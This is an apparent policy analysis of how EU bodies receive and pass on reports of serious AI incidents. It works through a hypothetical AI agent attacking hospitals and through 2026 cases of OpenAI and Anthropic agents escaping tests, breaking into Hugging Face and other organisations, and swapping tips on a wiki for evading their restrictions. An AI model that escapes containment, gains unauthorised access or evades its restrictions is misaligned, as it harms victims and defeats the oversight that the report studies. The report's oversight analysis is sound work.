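The hospitals' fuller notices are due on Thursday, at 03:00 and 09:00, but the cyber bodies should know a good deal before then. Once the two CSIRTs realise they are dealing with the same intruder, each should inform the other's country and ENISA. They can help the hospitals disconnect the appointment software and warn other hospitals to do the same. The software company's report should then reach the CSIRTs in every country where it sells the product. These steps can contain the attack on the victims'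 side before anyone in Europe knows that an AI agent is responsible.

Under the Code, the AI company has two days to report if the disruption is irreversible, and probably five if the hospitals can restore their systems from backups. With a five-day deadline, the AI Office might not hear of the attack until a week after it began, long after the company closed the account.

The report could still help the CSIRTs. The AI company has the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, which might show 15 more hospitals on the target list and passwords that the criminals can still use without the agent. Those hospitals would need to know on Wednesday. But the company has no clear duty to tell the CSIRTs, and the AI Office has no duty to forward the report.

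Several bodies could put the information together. The AI company could call both CSIRTs on Wednesday and report voluntarily under NIS2. It could also inform the national AI authorities if it considers that appropriate, and they might pass the report on. Slovenia had designated its AI authorities by June 2026, but Croatia had not, so the company might have nobody to inform there. Even in Slovenia, the link between the AI authorities and the cyber bodies is uncertain. NIS2 requires the cyber bodies to cooperate, as far as possible, with a list of other regulators and with authorities under "sector-specific" EU laws. The AI Act applies across all sectors, so it is unclear whether its authorities are included.

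A third possibility is that two colleagues inside the Commission connect the agent with the hospitals by talking to each other. The AI Office would have the company's report, while other Commission officials follow the CSIRTs' network. If the national authorities treat the attack as a large-scale incident, the Commission also takes part in EU-CyCLONe. But no rule in NIS2 or in the AI Act's articles on model supervision requires the AI Office and those other officials to discuss the case.

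If the agent had escaped from a laboratory test, the software company could have argued that it had no "actively exploited" vulnerability to report, because the Cyber Resilience Act's definition requires a malicious actor. The company would probably still have had to report a severe incident. The hospitals would have had to report the disruption whoever caused it.

A warning in the other direction, from a CSIRT to the AI company, might do more to stop the attack. Suppose that at 18:00 on Monday an analyst at the Slovenian CSIRT notices that the intruder behaves like an AI agent and recognises the model. NIS2 doesn't require the analyst to tell the AI Office, which couldn't close the account running the agent anyway, but the AI company could close it within minutes. If the analyst knew whom to call at the company and it acted at once, the agent would stop 40 hours earlier than it did.

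## Crisis channels for incidents that are not only cyberattacks

Besides cyber offence, the Commission's guidance lists three other systemic risks: attacks with biological and similar weapons, loss of control of a model, and large-scale manipulation. If a model helps someone make a toxin, police and doctors need to know, and a CSIRT can do little about it.

The EU has several crisis channels that could help with incidents that are not only cyberattacks. The laws governing these channels predate the AI Act and do not mention the AI Office, and the Act's articles on model supervision do not mention the channels. The AI Office can still access some of them because it is part of the Commission.

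| Channel | Who can start it | What that does | Who can then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Warning and Response System, for health threats | National health authorities or the Commission | Alerts health authorities across the EU; can lead to a risk assessment and joint consultations | National governments |
| Europol, the EU police agency | No formal activation | Shares and analyses information, supports investigations | National police |
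| Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC) | A country that needs help | Coordinates help from other countries | The countries giving and receiving help |
| ARGUS, the Commission's internal alert system | The Commission President | Brings the relevant departments together in a crisis committee | The Commission, within its existing powers |
| Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR), in the Council | The Council presidency; for information sharing, also EU officials jointly | Produces shared reports and proposals for the Council | Mainly member states |

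### Weapons and health threats

The Early Warning and Response System connects national health authorities, the Commission and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. Under the EU's 2022 law on serious cross-border threats to health, the national authorities or the Commission must send an alert if a threat meets three conditions. The first is that the threat is, or is likely to become, unusual, deadly, fast-growing or too much for one country to handle. The second is that it affects or could affect more than one member state, and the third is that it needs or could need a coordinated EU response.

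This duty falls on the Commission as well as on national authorities, and in law the AI Office is the Commission. If an incident report gave the office good evidence that a customer had used a model to produce a dangerous pathogen, the Commission would arguably have to send an alert. It would also have to share any information it held that could help coordinate the response, such as the pathogen's type and origin. Of all these channels, this one comes closest to requiring the office to forward a report about a model. But the law does not specify how the information gets from the AI Office to the Commission's health officials, who work in a different department.

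The duty also starts late, because the law covers only serious health hazards that spread across borders or carry a significant risk of doing so. A conversation in which a model explains how to grow a pathogen probably doesn't qualify until someone has the pathogen or is close to having it. The law's list of hazards does not include nuclear or radiological threats.

After an alert, an EU agency can assess the risk, and it must cooperate with Europol if the threat comes from terrorism or crime. Member states then coordinate their responses in the Health Security Committee, which the Commission chairs but cannot vote in. The Commission can recommend measures and formally recognise a public health emergency, immediately if necessary, but specific measures such as quarantines "remain the responsibility of national governments", according to the European Commission's *Crisis management*.

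Before anyone releases a toxin, the police matter more than the health authorities because the police can search the suspect's home and seize what they find. Europol can't do this, since the EU treaties leave coercive measures to national authorities, but it can send information to a national force and ask it to open an investigation. Neither Article 55 of the AI Act nor Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice lists Europol or the police as recipients of a report. An AI company that suspects an attack would do best to call the police directly, without waiting for the AI Office to find the right force.

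Many weapons cases may produce no report to forward, because companies don't have to report near misses. A company may see its model help a customer with a weapon, but it can't see what the customer does next. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, therefore argue for escalating such cases immediately, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

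The argument is persuasive where there is little time to intervene, the likely harm is severe and irreversible, and no single party can see both the warning signs and the outcome. But a crisis channel would not catch every case. When Gomez and colleagues applied their eight-step procedure to ten incidents, five qualified for international escalation, two for a lesser alert, and three, including an alleged ricin plot, for neither.

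If an attack did happen, the affected country could ask others for help through the ERCC, an operations room that is staffed around the clock, according to Ball's *Inside the EU's crisis war room*. When hantavirus broke out on the ship MV Hondius, the centre handled communications between at least ten member states that were bringing their citizens home, and negotiated a common quarantine regime. Poland Insight's *The EU Crisis Centre Intervenes Dozens of Times Each Year* counts 64 activations under the EU's civil protection mechanism in 2025. Most of this work doesn't depend on an AI incident report, because a country with too many patients needs the same beds and doctors whether or not a model helped cause the outbreak.

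### Loss of control

No EU crisis body appears to be specifically responsible for handling loss of control of an AI model. When an escaped agent breaks into computer networks, as in the July intrusion at Hugging Face, the cybersecurity bodies can at least help the victims. They would have less to do if an agent rented servers under a false name and ran copies of itself there, because no victim would be reporting an attack. The companies renting out the servers would be best placed to stop it, along with the model's provider if the agent still depended on the provider's servers.

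If the incident grew large enough, ARGUS and the IPCR could apply, because neither depends on a particular cause. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 December 2005 amending its internal Rules of Procedure* (2006) created ARGUS for major crises that cross several policy areas, "whatever their cause". ARGUS consists of a permanent internal network on which departments share information in real time, and a coordination process that the Commission President can start alone or at the request of another commissioner. The President can start this process before any harm has happened, in response to a "foreseeable or imminent threat".

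When the process starts, the relevant departments meet in a Crisis Coordination Committee under a Deputy Secretary-General. The committee follows the situation, works out options and checks that departments carry out what the Commission decides. It would bring the people needed for an urgent decision into one meeting, but it gives the Commission no new power over an AI company, and decisions still go through the normal Commission procedures.

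The 2005 list of core members includes the departments for health, justice, trade and the Commission's own computer systems, but not the department responsible for digital policy. Any other department can join on request if it appoints a contact person and arranges stand-by duty. It is unclear whether the department that contains the AI Office has joined. If it has, someone there should be reachable at night, though that person may not be able to open or assess a report about a frontier model.

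The IPCR operates one level higher, among the national governments in the Council. *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1993* defines a crisis as a situation with such wide impact or political significance that it needs a timely response at EU political level. A single escaped agent that a company stopped within a day would be very unlikely to meet this definition. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency decides whether to activate the IPCR, and any member state can ask it to. The IPCR was first activated in October 2015, for the refugee and migration crisis.

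The arrangements have two levels of activation. In information-sharing mode, the Commission and the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, produce regular reports on the situation. In full mode, the presidency also leads roundtables that prepare proposals for the Council to decide on. It can invite outside experts and other relevant parties, so a provider's engineers could explain to governments what their model was doing. The arrangements do not give the Council power to order the provider to stop the model, and they leave member states' existing powers in place. Governments can withhold information if they think disclosing it would harm their essential security interests.

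The Commission can't activate full mode, but its officials can start information-sharing mode together with the Council's secretariat and the EEAS, after consulting the presidency. They can also take the smaller step of asking for a "monitoring page" on the Council's protected web platform, which the secretariat can create with the presidency's agreement. Governments could use it to share information about an incident before anyone has declared a crisis. Only designated people can access the platform, which should ease some of the AI Office's concerns about trade secrets. A monitoring page is probably the most practical way to tell all 27 governments about an AI incident that is worrying but not yet a crisis.

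### Large-scale manipulation

Manipulation is difficult to fit into a crisis channel because the crisis may not begin at any particular moment. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that continue at a low level across a very large population. They cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A company that looks at one conversation at a time might find nothing serious enough to report.

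If a crisis channel treated an ongoing harm as a permanent emergency, people would soon ignore its alerts. Gomez and colleagues propose instead that companies agree on common categories of harm and escalate when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This is sensible for harms that companies can count, but it would work less well for political influence campaigns, because their organisers try to make them look like ordinary opinion.

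If a campaign of AI-written posts appears just before an election, the Commission's most direct power is over the platforms that carry the posts. Under the Digital Services Act, if extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health, the Commission can act on the recommendation of a board of national regulators and require the largest platforms to take measures. National authorities remain responsible for running the election and prosecuting any crimes. If a foreign government is behind the campaign, the European External Action Service (EEAS) could support activating the EU's Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR).

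The officials who supervise platforms work in the same Commission department as the AI Office, so an informal exchange is easier here than for a health threat.

### Plans and exercises

No public document from 2025 or 2026 appears to set out when the AI Office should use ARGUS, the health alert system or the IPCR, or who in the office should do it. Large cyber crises are better covered, because the Council of the European Union's (2025) recommendation on managing them, the Cyber Blueprint, explicitly refers to the IPCR.

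As with ENISA, officials can make contact informally without a published procedure. An AI Office official who read about an attempt to make a pathogen could call a colleague in the health department within minutes. But unless the Commission has internal instructions for such cases, the call depends on an AI specialist recognising a health emergency and knowing who to call.

The European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) describes EU crisis management as "mostly reactive" and says it makes too little use of early warning tools. One resulting proposal is a Crisis Coordination Hub. PreventionWeb's *Proposal to update the Regulation of the EU Civil Protection Mechanism (UCPM)* describes the Hub as building on the ERCC to improve how the EU anticipates, monitors and responds to complex crises. The Hub would be a natural place to send a warning about an AI incident that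 affected several sectors at once, but it does not exist yet. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the law in November 2026, according to BILL's legislative tracker, *Union Civil Protection Mechanism and Union support for health emergency preparedness*.

In its July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the European Commission says it wants to support a European capacity for evaluating AI models by 2027. This capacity should produce "early warning signals" about risks in areas including biotechnology, and its evaluations would also support the AI Office's regulatory work. This could give the office better evidence about a dangerous model before an incident, but the office would still need a way to pass on an urgent warning.

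The ERCC has shown interest in AI mainly as a tool. It requested the scientific advice behind *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), which covers the opportunities and risks of using AI in crisis work. China has gone further in treating AI as a possible cause of emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing doesn't prove that anyone is ready to respond, but it makes it harder for officials to deny responsibility for AI emergencies.

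The AI Office does not appear to have announced its own crisis exercise, but researchers have run exercises with national governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the governments lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

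The scenario was a cyber crisis, so it did not test the health or police channels, but several of its lessons apply to them too. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis when they should have been responding. They also found specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings.

The participants had no independent way to assess the model and relied on what its developer chose to share. They wanted a structured flow of information from AI companies to governments. Serious incident reports could be part of that flow if they reached ministers in Berlin or The Hague.

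## What happened to the incidents of 2026

In four incidents in 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI or Anthropic ended up on someone else's systems. All four happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but the duty to report serious incidents already applied.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Report to the AI Office | Known response from authorities |
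|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSEwiki (OpenAI) | About two months in spring | By 4 September, through researchers; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Disputed | The Commission was "looking into it" |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | 11 September, through researchers | No formal report by 18 September | The AI Office was in contact with OpenAI |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Shortly before 16 July | 16 July, through the victim; OpenAI named its models on 21 July | Yes, apparently before 21 July | The Commission demanded information |
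| Three outside organisations (Anthropic) | Summer | Late July, through Anthropic | Anthropic told the Commission first, but perhaps not in a formal report | The Commission demanded information |

In all three OpenAI cases, outsiders published something about the incident before the company did.

### Hugging Face

OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. By then it had contained the intrusion and informed law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but it did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

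The victim therefore contained this attack itself, without knowing whose agent it was fighting. The intruders had been inside for roughly four days, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The Code of Practice gives a provider longer than that to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI could have met its deadline and still told the AI Office only after the attack had ended.

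A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public". For the Hugging Face incident, that presumably means before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, but the official's words would fit a message sent that morning or several days earlier. The timing matters because, if the Commission heard early, it knew who was behind the attack while Hugging Face was publicly saying that it did not know.

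Under the Code's five-day limit, OpenAI had to report by 21 July if it first recognised its agents in Hugging Face's post of 16 July, or earlier if its own staff had noticed the escape before then.

OpenAI filed a report on the breach, though it may not have been required to. The company has said that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption for testing before release probably puts the breach outside the reporting duty.

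Law enforcement is the only kind of public authority that Hugging Face is known to have told about the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, but The Record could not establish whether the company would withdraw its complaint. Security specialists elsewhere could learn the technical details in early August, about three weeks after the attack, when speakers presented them at the Black Hat security conference.

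### Anthropic's three organisations

During testing, Anthropic's Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anthropic disclosed this in late July, shortly after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face.

The Commission official's statement of 31 July covers this case too, so the Commission heard from Anthropic before the public did. The official's word "bilaterally" could mean either that Anthropic filed a serious incident report or that it simply contacted officials it already knew.

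Unlike a formal report, an informal notice doesn't commit the company to the follow-up reports that the Code requires. It also gives an official less to forward to other authorities, since a phone call may leave no document.

### DSEwiki and the disputed report

For about two months in spring, OpenAI's agents used DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers, to swap test answers and tips for evading their restrictions. They left about 18,000 messages.

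Outside researchers found the messages, and details emerged for about two weeks before OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. According to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026), Reuters reported that the company's leadership had already known for weeks.

Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the wiki. When reporters asked about the wiki at a briefing on 7 September, the Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied, "We have indeed received an incident report," according to an AFP story that Deccan Chronicle published as *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). Reuters also understood him to be confirming a report about the wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

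Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki incident. It linked this claim to an earlier Euractiv story whose headline included the phrase "not just a tick-box". Regnier had used those words about incident reports on 7 September, so the agencies and Euractiv were probably describing the same briefing.

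One possible explanation is that Regnier answered a question about the wiki by referring to the report on Hugging Face. Another is that OpenAI had sent a document about the wiki that Euractiv didn't count as a formal report. A third is that Euractiv was wrong.

The quotation fits the agencies' version better, because Regnier had just said that the Commission was "fully aware of the incident" and went on to say that the Commission was looking into it. But the conflict remains unresolved, because the quoted words do not name the wiki and Euractiv repeated its claim in an article for which it had spoken to a Commission spokesperson.

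Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions about OpenAI from these two versions. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, relies on the agencies' version and concludes that OpenAI may have reported more than the law requires. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" rather narrowly, since it reported only the worst of its known cases. The Commission could settle the matter without revealing trade secrets by naming the incidents it has reports on.

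The report, if it exists, may have been late. Regnier would not say when it arrived. If OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks by 5 September and the company reported it only then, it would have missed the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches and perhaps the 15-day deadline for harm to property. OpenAI could argue that neither deadline applied, because messages on an abandoned wiki probably fall below the legal threshold.

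DSEwiki is also the only case that lasted long enough for a regulator to intervene. Two months was ample time for the AI Office to call OpenAI and ask it to stop the agents, which it could have done without formal powers. But nobody is known to have alerted the office while the agents were active.

### RubyGems

In May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, a public registry from which programmers download software. Independent researchers said the agents also tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI described the agents' tasks as harmless and said the agents had retrieved public information. It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any flaw.

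The researchers published their account on 11 September, about four months after the event. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. This evidence is firmer than Euractiv's claim about DSEwiki, because the spokesperson was answering a question about this case.

By OpenAI's account, there was nothing to report, but the researchers describe an attempted attack, which would probably count as a near miss under the Code unless it caused serious harm. A company can therefore avoid a formal report even when outsiders have evidence that its agents tried to break into something.

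The AI Office could still ask questions, and it did. But it seems to have been reacting to a publication anyone could read, so in this case the reporting system gave it no visible advantage over the public.

### OpenAI's own framework

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing unexpected behaviour by its systems. It promised a framework within weeks and said it was working with dozens of regulators worldwide. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reports that the company also admitted its incident reporting needed to improve.

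The framework followed on 16 September. It is an internal procedure for faster reporting of misalignment, where a model takes actions its developers did not intend. OpenAI disclosed several more cases at the same time.

Such a framework could cover events like the one on DSEwiki, which the AI Act's harm-based reporting duty probably leaves out. Publication also informs people who wouldn't receive a report under any rule. If OpenAI announces that its agents have been using other people's websites, a CSIRT in Germany can read the announcement on the same day as the AI Office.

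But the company writes these rules and can change them, and the Commission can't fine it for breaking a promise that is not part of the Act. Publication is also a poor way to share information that attackers could use, such as an unfixed flaw, or to warn one particular victim. In those cases the company still needs to contact the right authority or organisation privately.

The Commission told Euractiv that it was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models. It did not say it would treat OpenAI's framework as a way of meeting the legal duty.

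### Whether anyone passed the reports on

Authorities in Germany, France and Ireland had an obvious interest in these incidents, because DSEwiki is a German-language site, Hugging Face has an office in Paris, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Dublin. But Germany's cybersecurity agency (BSI) and Bundesnetzagentur, France's cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), Ireland's authorities and ENISA do not appear to have said publicly that they received a report on any of the four.

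### From contact to formal questions

The Commission first responded by talking to the companies. On 31 July, senior officials said that AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). An official also did not rule out a more formal follow-up.

That follow-up began on 24 August, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes them as less simple than the title suggested. It reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their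 duties under Article 55.

The questions were general and went to more companies than the two with known incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that these requests concerned security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

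On 9 October, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the European Commission was demanding information about the incidents themselves from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. The same day, Virkkunen held a special meeting with the scientific panel. According to the Commission, they discussed the loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

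The panel helped to write the questions. European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists what the AI Office wanted to know:

- every instance in which the companies' models had breached containment;
- whether any of these had affected the EU;
- what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and in their safety and security practices as a result.

The first question goes well beyond the reporting duty because it covers escapes that harmed nobody and escapes that outsiders have not discovered. If the companies answered fully, the AI Office may now know of incidents that nobody else outside the companies knows about. But a one-off request is a poor substitute for regular reporting because it captures only incidents that happened before the companies answered.

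The second question matters most for where the reports are sent next. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission wanted more detail on whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations. The AI Office was asking this in October, more than two months after both companies had made their incidents public.

The Commission may have known part of the answer informally and wanted a binding reply. But if it didn't know the country, it could not have told the right national authority in July. Commitment 9 doesn't require reports to name the country, which would explain such a gap.

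### Who heard first

Brando Benifei, one of the five members of the European Parliament who had written to the Commission in May about the AI Office's resources, complained that he had learned of an incident from a company's blog. The Commission says the two providers had informed it before they disclosed anything publicly.

The Commission can receive a report in confidence on Monday and a member of Parliament can learn of the incident from the news on Wednesday, because Article 55 does not entitle Parliament to see the report. In that case, Benifei's complaint is as much about the Commission as the companies, since the Commission could have told a parliamentary committee in confidence, or at least confirmed that a report existed.

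The Commission's account also covers only the cases it was discussing in July, those involving Hugging Face and Anthropic's three organisations. Researchers, not OpenAI, made the RubyGems incident public, and a week later OpenAI had filed no formal report on it. The Commission has not said whether it heard about the DSEwiki incident before the first details emerged. Its statement on 31 July is good evidence that providers will tell it about a major breach they are about to announce, but little evidence of whether they will report incidents they have no plans to announce.

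Virkkunen nevertheless maintained on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The two July cases give that view some support, because the Commission was informed early and later used its powers to request more information. The view is much harder to reconcile with the two spring cases, which outside researchers detected. It is also unclear whether the rules cover the July cases. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were debating in September whether to update the Act for models still in testing.

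### Toward formal investigations

By October the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had also subpoenaed the two companies for records on AI safety incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". A subpoena, like the AI Office's request for information, obtains evidence about an incident after it is over.

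On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. Euronews had described the Commission as investigating the two companies since October, but in December the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The case would then be about what the companies did before their agents escaped, not how quickly they reported the escapes. This approach makes sense for the incidents involving Hugging Face and Anthropic's three organisations, since the Commission says both companies told it before the public. The Commission would still have to overcome the argument that the Act does not apply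 to research before release.

An investigation opened in December would begin more than four months after OpenAI identified its models. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because the Commission had no enforcement powers for the first 12 days and then had to give the companies time to answer. But OpenAI and its competitors had released several new models in the meantime, so any order would probably apply to a newer generation of models than the one that broke into Hugging Face.

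## Proposals for a duty to pass reports on, and the case against

EU law already requires financial supervisors to pass on incident reports, a duty the AI Act lacks for models. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major failures of their computer systems and attacks on them. The supervisor that receives a report must then send the details to other authorities.

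### How financial supervisors pass reports on

Suppose attackers disable the payment system of a large Portuguese bank. Article 19 of DORA sets out what happens next:

1. The bank reports to its national supervisor within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, according to The Art of Service's *DORA-Art.19*. A fuller report follows within 72 hours and a final one about a month later.
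2. The national supervisor immediately sends the report to the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area.
3. The national supervisor also sends the details "in a timely manner" to the European Banking Authority (EBA) and to the NIS2 authority, contact point or CSIRT. If the attack threatens the bank's critical functions, it informs the resolution authority, which deals with failing banks.
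4. The EBA and the ECB consult ENISA and assess whether the incident matters to other member states. If it does, they notify the supervisors there as soon as possible.
5. Those supervisors must, where appropriate, take the measures needed to protect the immediate stability of the financial system.

For insurers and investment firms, two other EU authorities take the EBA's place.

Under Article 19(6) of DORA (Official Journal of the EU, 2022), the supervisor, a public authority, chooses the recipients "as applicable", according to their responsibilities, from a list that includes CSIRTs. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice uses the same phrase, but the company chooses, and the Code's list does not include CSIRTs.

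The national supervisor can inspect the bank, order it to fix its systems and impose penalties. According to FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial supervisor, the national supervisor must confirm receipt of every report. It may also give the firm feedback, share anonymised information about similar threats and discuss how to limit the damage across the financial sector. The CSIRT can help the bank's technicians. The EBA mainly assesses and coordinates.

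*ICT-related incident management, classification and reporting* requires financial firms to give their supervisor enough information to judge how significant an incident is and whether it could affect other countries. By contrast, an AI provider following Commitment 9 doesn't have to name the country where the harm occurred. A member state can also require financial firms to send copies of their reports directly to the NIS2 authority or the CSIRT, so that neither has to wait for the supervisor to forward them.

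Authorities share these reports with each other in full. Advisera's *Article 12* reproduces the rule that the details they share must contain "the same level of information, without any anonymisation" as the firm's own report. Supervisors anonymise the details only when they warn other firms.

DORA is a good model for legal drafting, but there is little evidence yet about how well it works. In their yearly report on major incidents, the three EU financial authorities (ESAs, 2026) still expected the quality and comparability of the data to improve significantly. DORA's requirement to pass reports on "in a timely manner" also doesn't guarantee that a CSIRT learns of an attack on the same day.

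The comparison with AI is also limited. A bank that reports an attack is usually the victim, so everyone who receives the report knows whom to help. An AI company usually reports harm to somebody else, so the AI Office may have to identify the victims before it knows which country to contact.

### The single entry point

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports. A company would file one report on a website run by ENISA, which would send it to each authority entitled to receive it. The proposal is part of a Digital Omnibus that amends the EU's data, privacy and cybersecurity laws and is separate from the Omnibus on AI that became law in July 2026.

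Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* lists the reports the entry point would cover: those under NIS2, DORA, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the eIDAS rules on electronic identification, and the directive on the resilience of critical entities. Reports under electricity and aviation rules would follow. The list does not include AI Act reports.

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the principle as "report once, share many". In practice, it would change how a report travels more than who receives it, although the phrase sounds like a duty to forward reports. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that for NIS2 the triggers, contents and deadlines would stay the same, and that the portal would forward each notice to the national bodies that NIS2 already names. ENISA would be a technical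 service provider that checks each notice's format.

Many governments disliked the idea anyway. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission and ENISA held two technical workshops, the second with more than 150 participants from member states, and concluded that the system could accommodate different national requirements. Tar and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform* that in February the two bodies offered member states a formal role in designing and overseeing the system.

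A month later France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden rejected the plan in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argued that victims trust their national CSIRT, which helps them while it takes their report. They also said that most organisations operate in only one or a few countries and so gain little from an EU portal, and warned that a store of incident reports from all 27 countries would be a very attractive target for attackers. They wanted ENISA to run a public website that explains where to report but collects no reports.

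CENTR, which represents the registries that run national internet domains such as .fr and .de, made a similar case. It supports simpler reporting but thinks an EU-level portal would mostly help a small number of companies, usually from outside the EU. The leading AI companies largely fit that description, so its objection is weaker for AI reports than for reports from a Dutch hospital.

The Council largely sided with the critics. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note from the Cypriot presidency, describes national entry points that each country can configure, with optional open-source software from ENISA. On 21 October the member states agreed a similar negotiating position. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), this position would replace the EU-level entry point with one in each country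 and add an EU information point.

Talks with the European Parliament can't begin until Parliament has its own position. Two of its committees published a joint draft in June that included cybersecurity measures, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Divisions within the largest political group had paused Parliament's work by early December, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. Any version of the entry point is therefore very unlikely to become law before 2027.

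The Council's version would not suit reports about AI models well, since those go to one office in Brussels. But a national platform can serve several regulators at once. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), Luxembourg told the other governments about SERIMA, an open-source platform that can handle reports for many sectors, regulators and laws. If the AI Office could send a warning to such a platform, the country's AI and cyber authorities could both read it there.

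### Proposals for AI incident reports

Few published proposals seem to directly address where a model incident report should go after it reaches the AI Office. The clearest is from DIGITALEUROPE, an association of technology companies, which asks in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) for "a genuinely single entry point" that also covers the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act.

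The portal would spare a company such as Microsoft from reporting the same event on several websites. But it would deliver each report only to the recipients named in the relevant law, and Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't list CSIRTs. Legislators would also have to add CSIRTs to that list for them to receive AI incident reports through the portal.

The Commission has taken smaller steps. Its July action plan asks ENISA to explore how AI providers could share information about attackers, which would give the cyber bodies some facts without involving the AI Office. In its draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) also seeks to align AI Act incident monitoring with the common reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A shared format would make it easier to match a provider's report with a victim's, but the guidance does not cover reports about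 general-purpose models.

Other proposals concern when to escalate an incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues want agreed criteria, and the officials in the German, Dutch and French crisis exercises wanted agreed thresholds and a structured flow of information from AI companies. The AI Act has no severity scale, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident does not rank its four harms. The Code's deadlines vary with the type of harm, but they only determine how fast the provider reports. With agreed severity levels, the AI Office could forward the worst reports automatically, without waiting for an official to decide that one looked alarming.

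The think tank Pour Demain has called for at least 160 supervisory staff. This would give the AI Office more people to read reports, but would not oblige them to pass any on. Christoph hopes that the office's enforcement will produce "portable" information that regulators outside the EU can build on. For a European victim of an American company's agent, that could be as useful as sharing within the EU.

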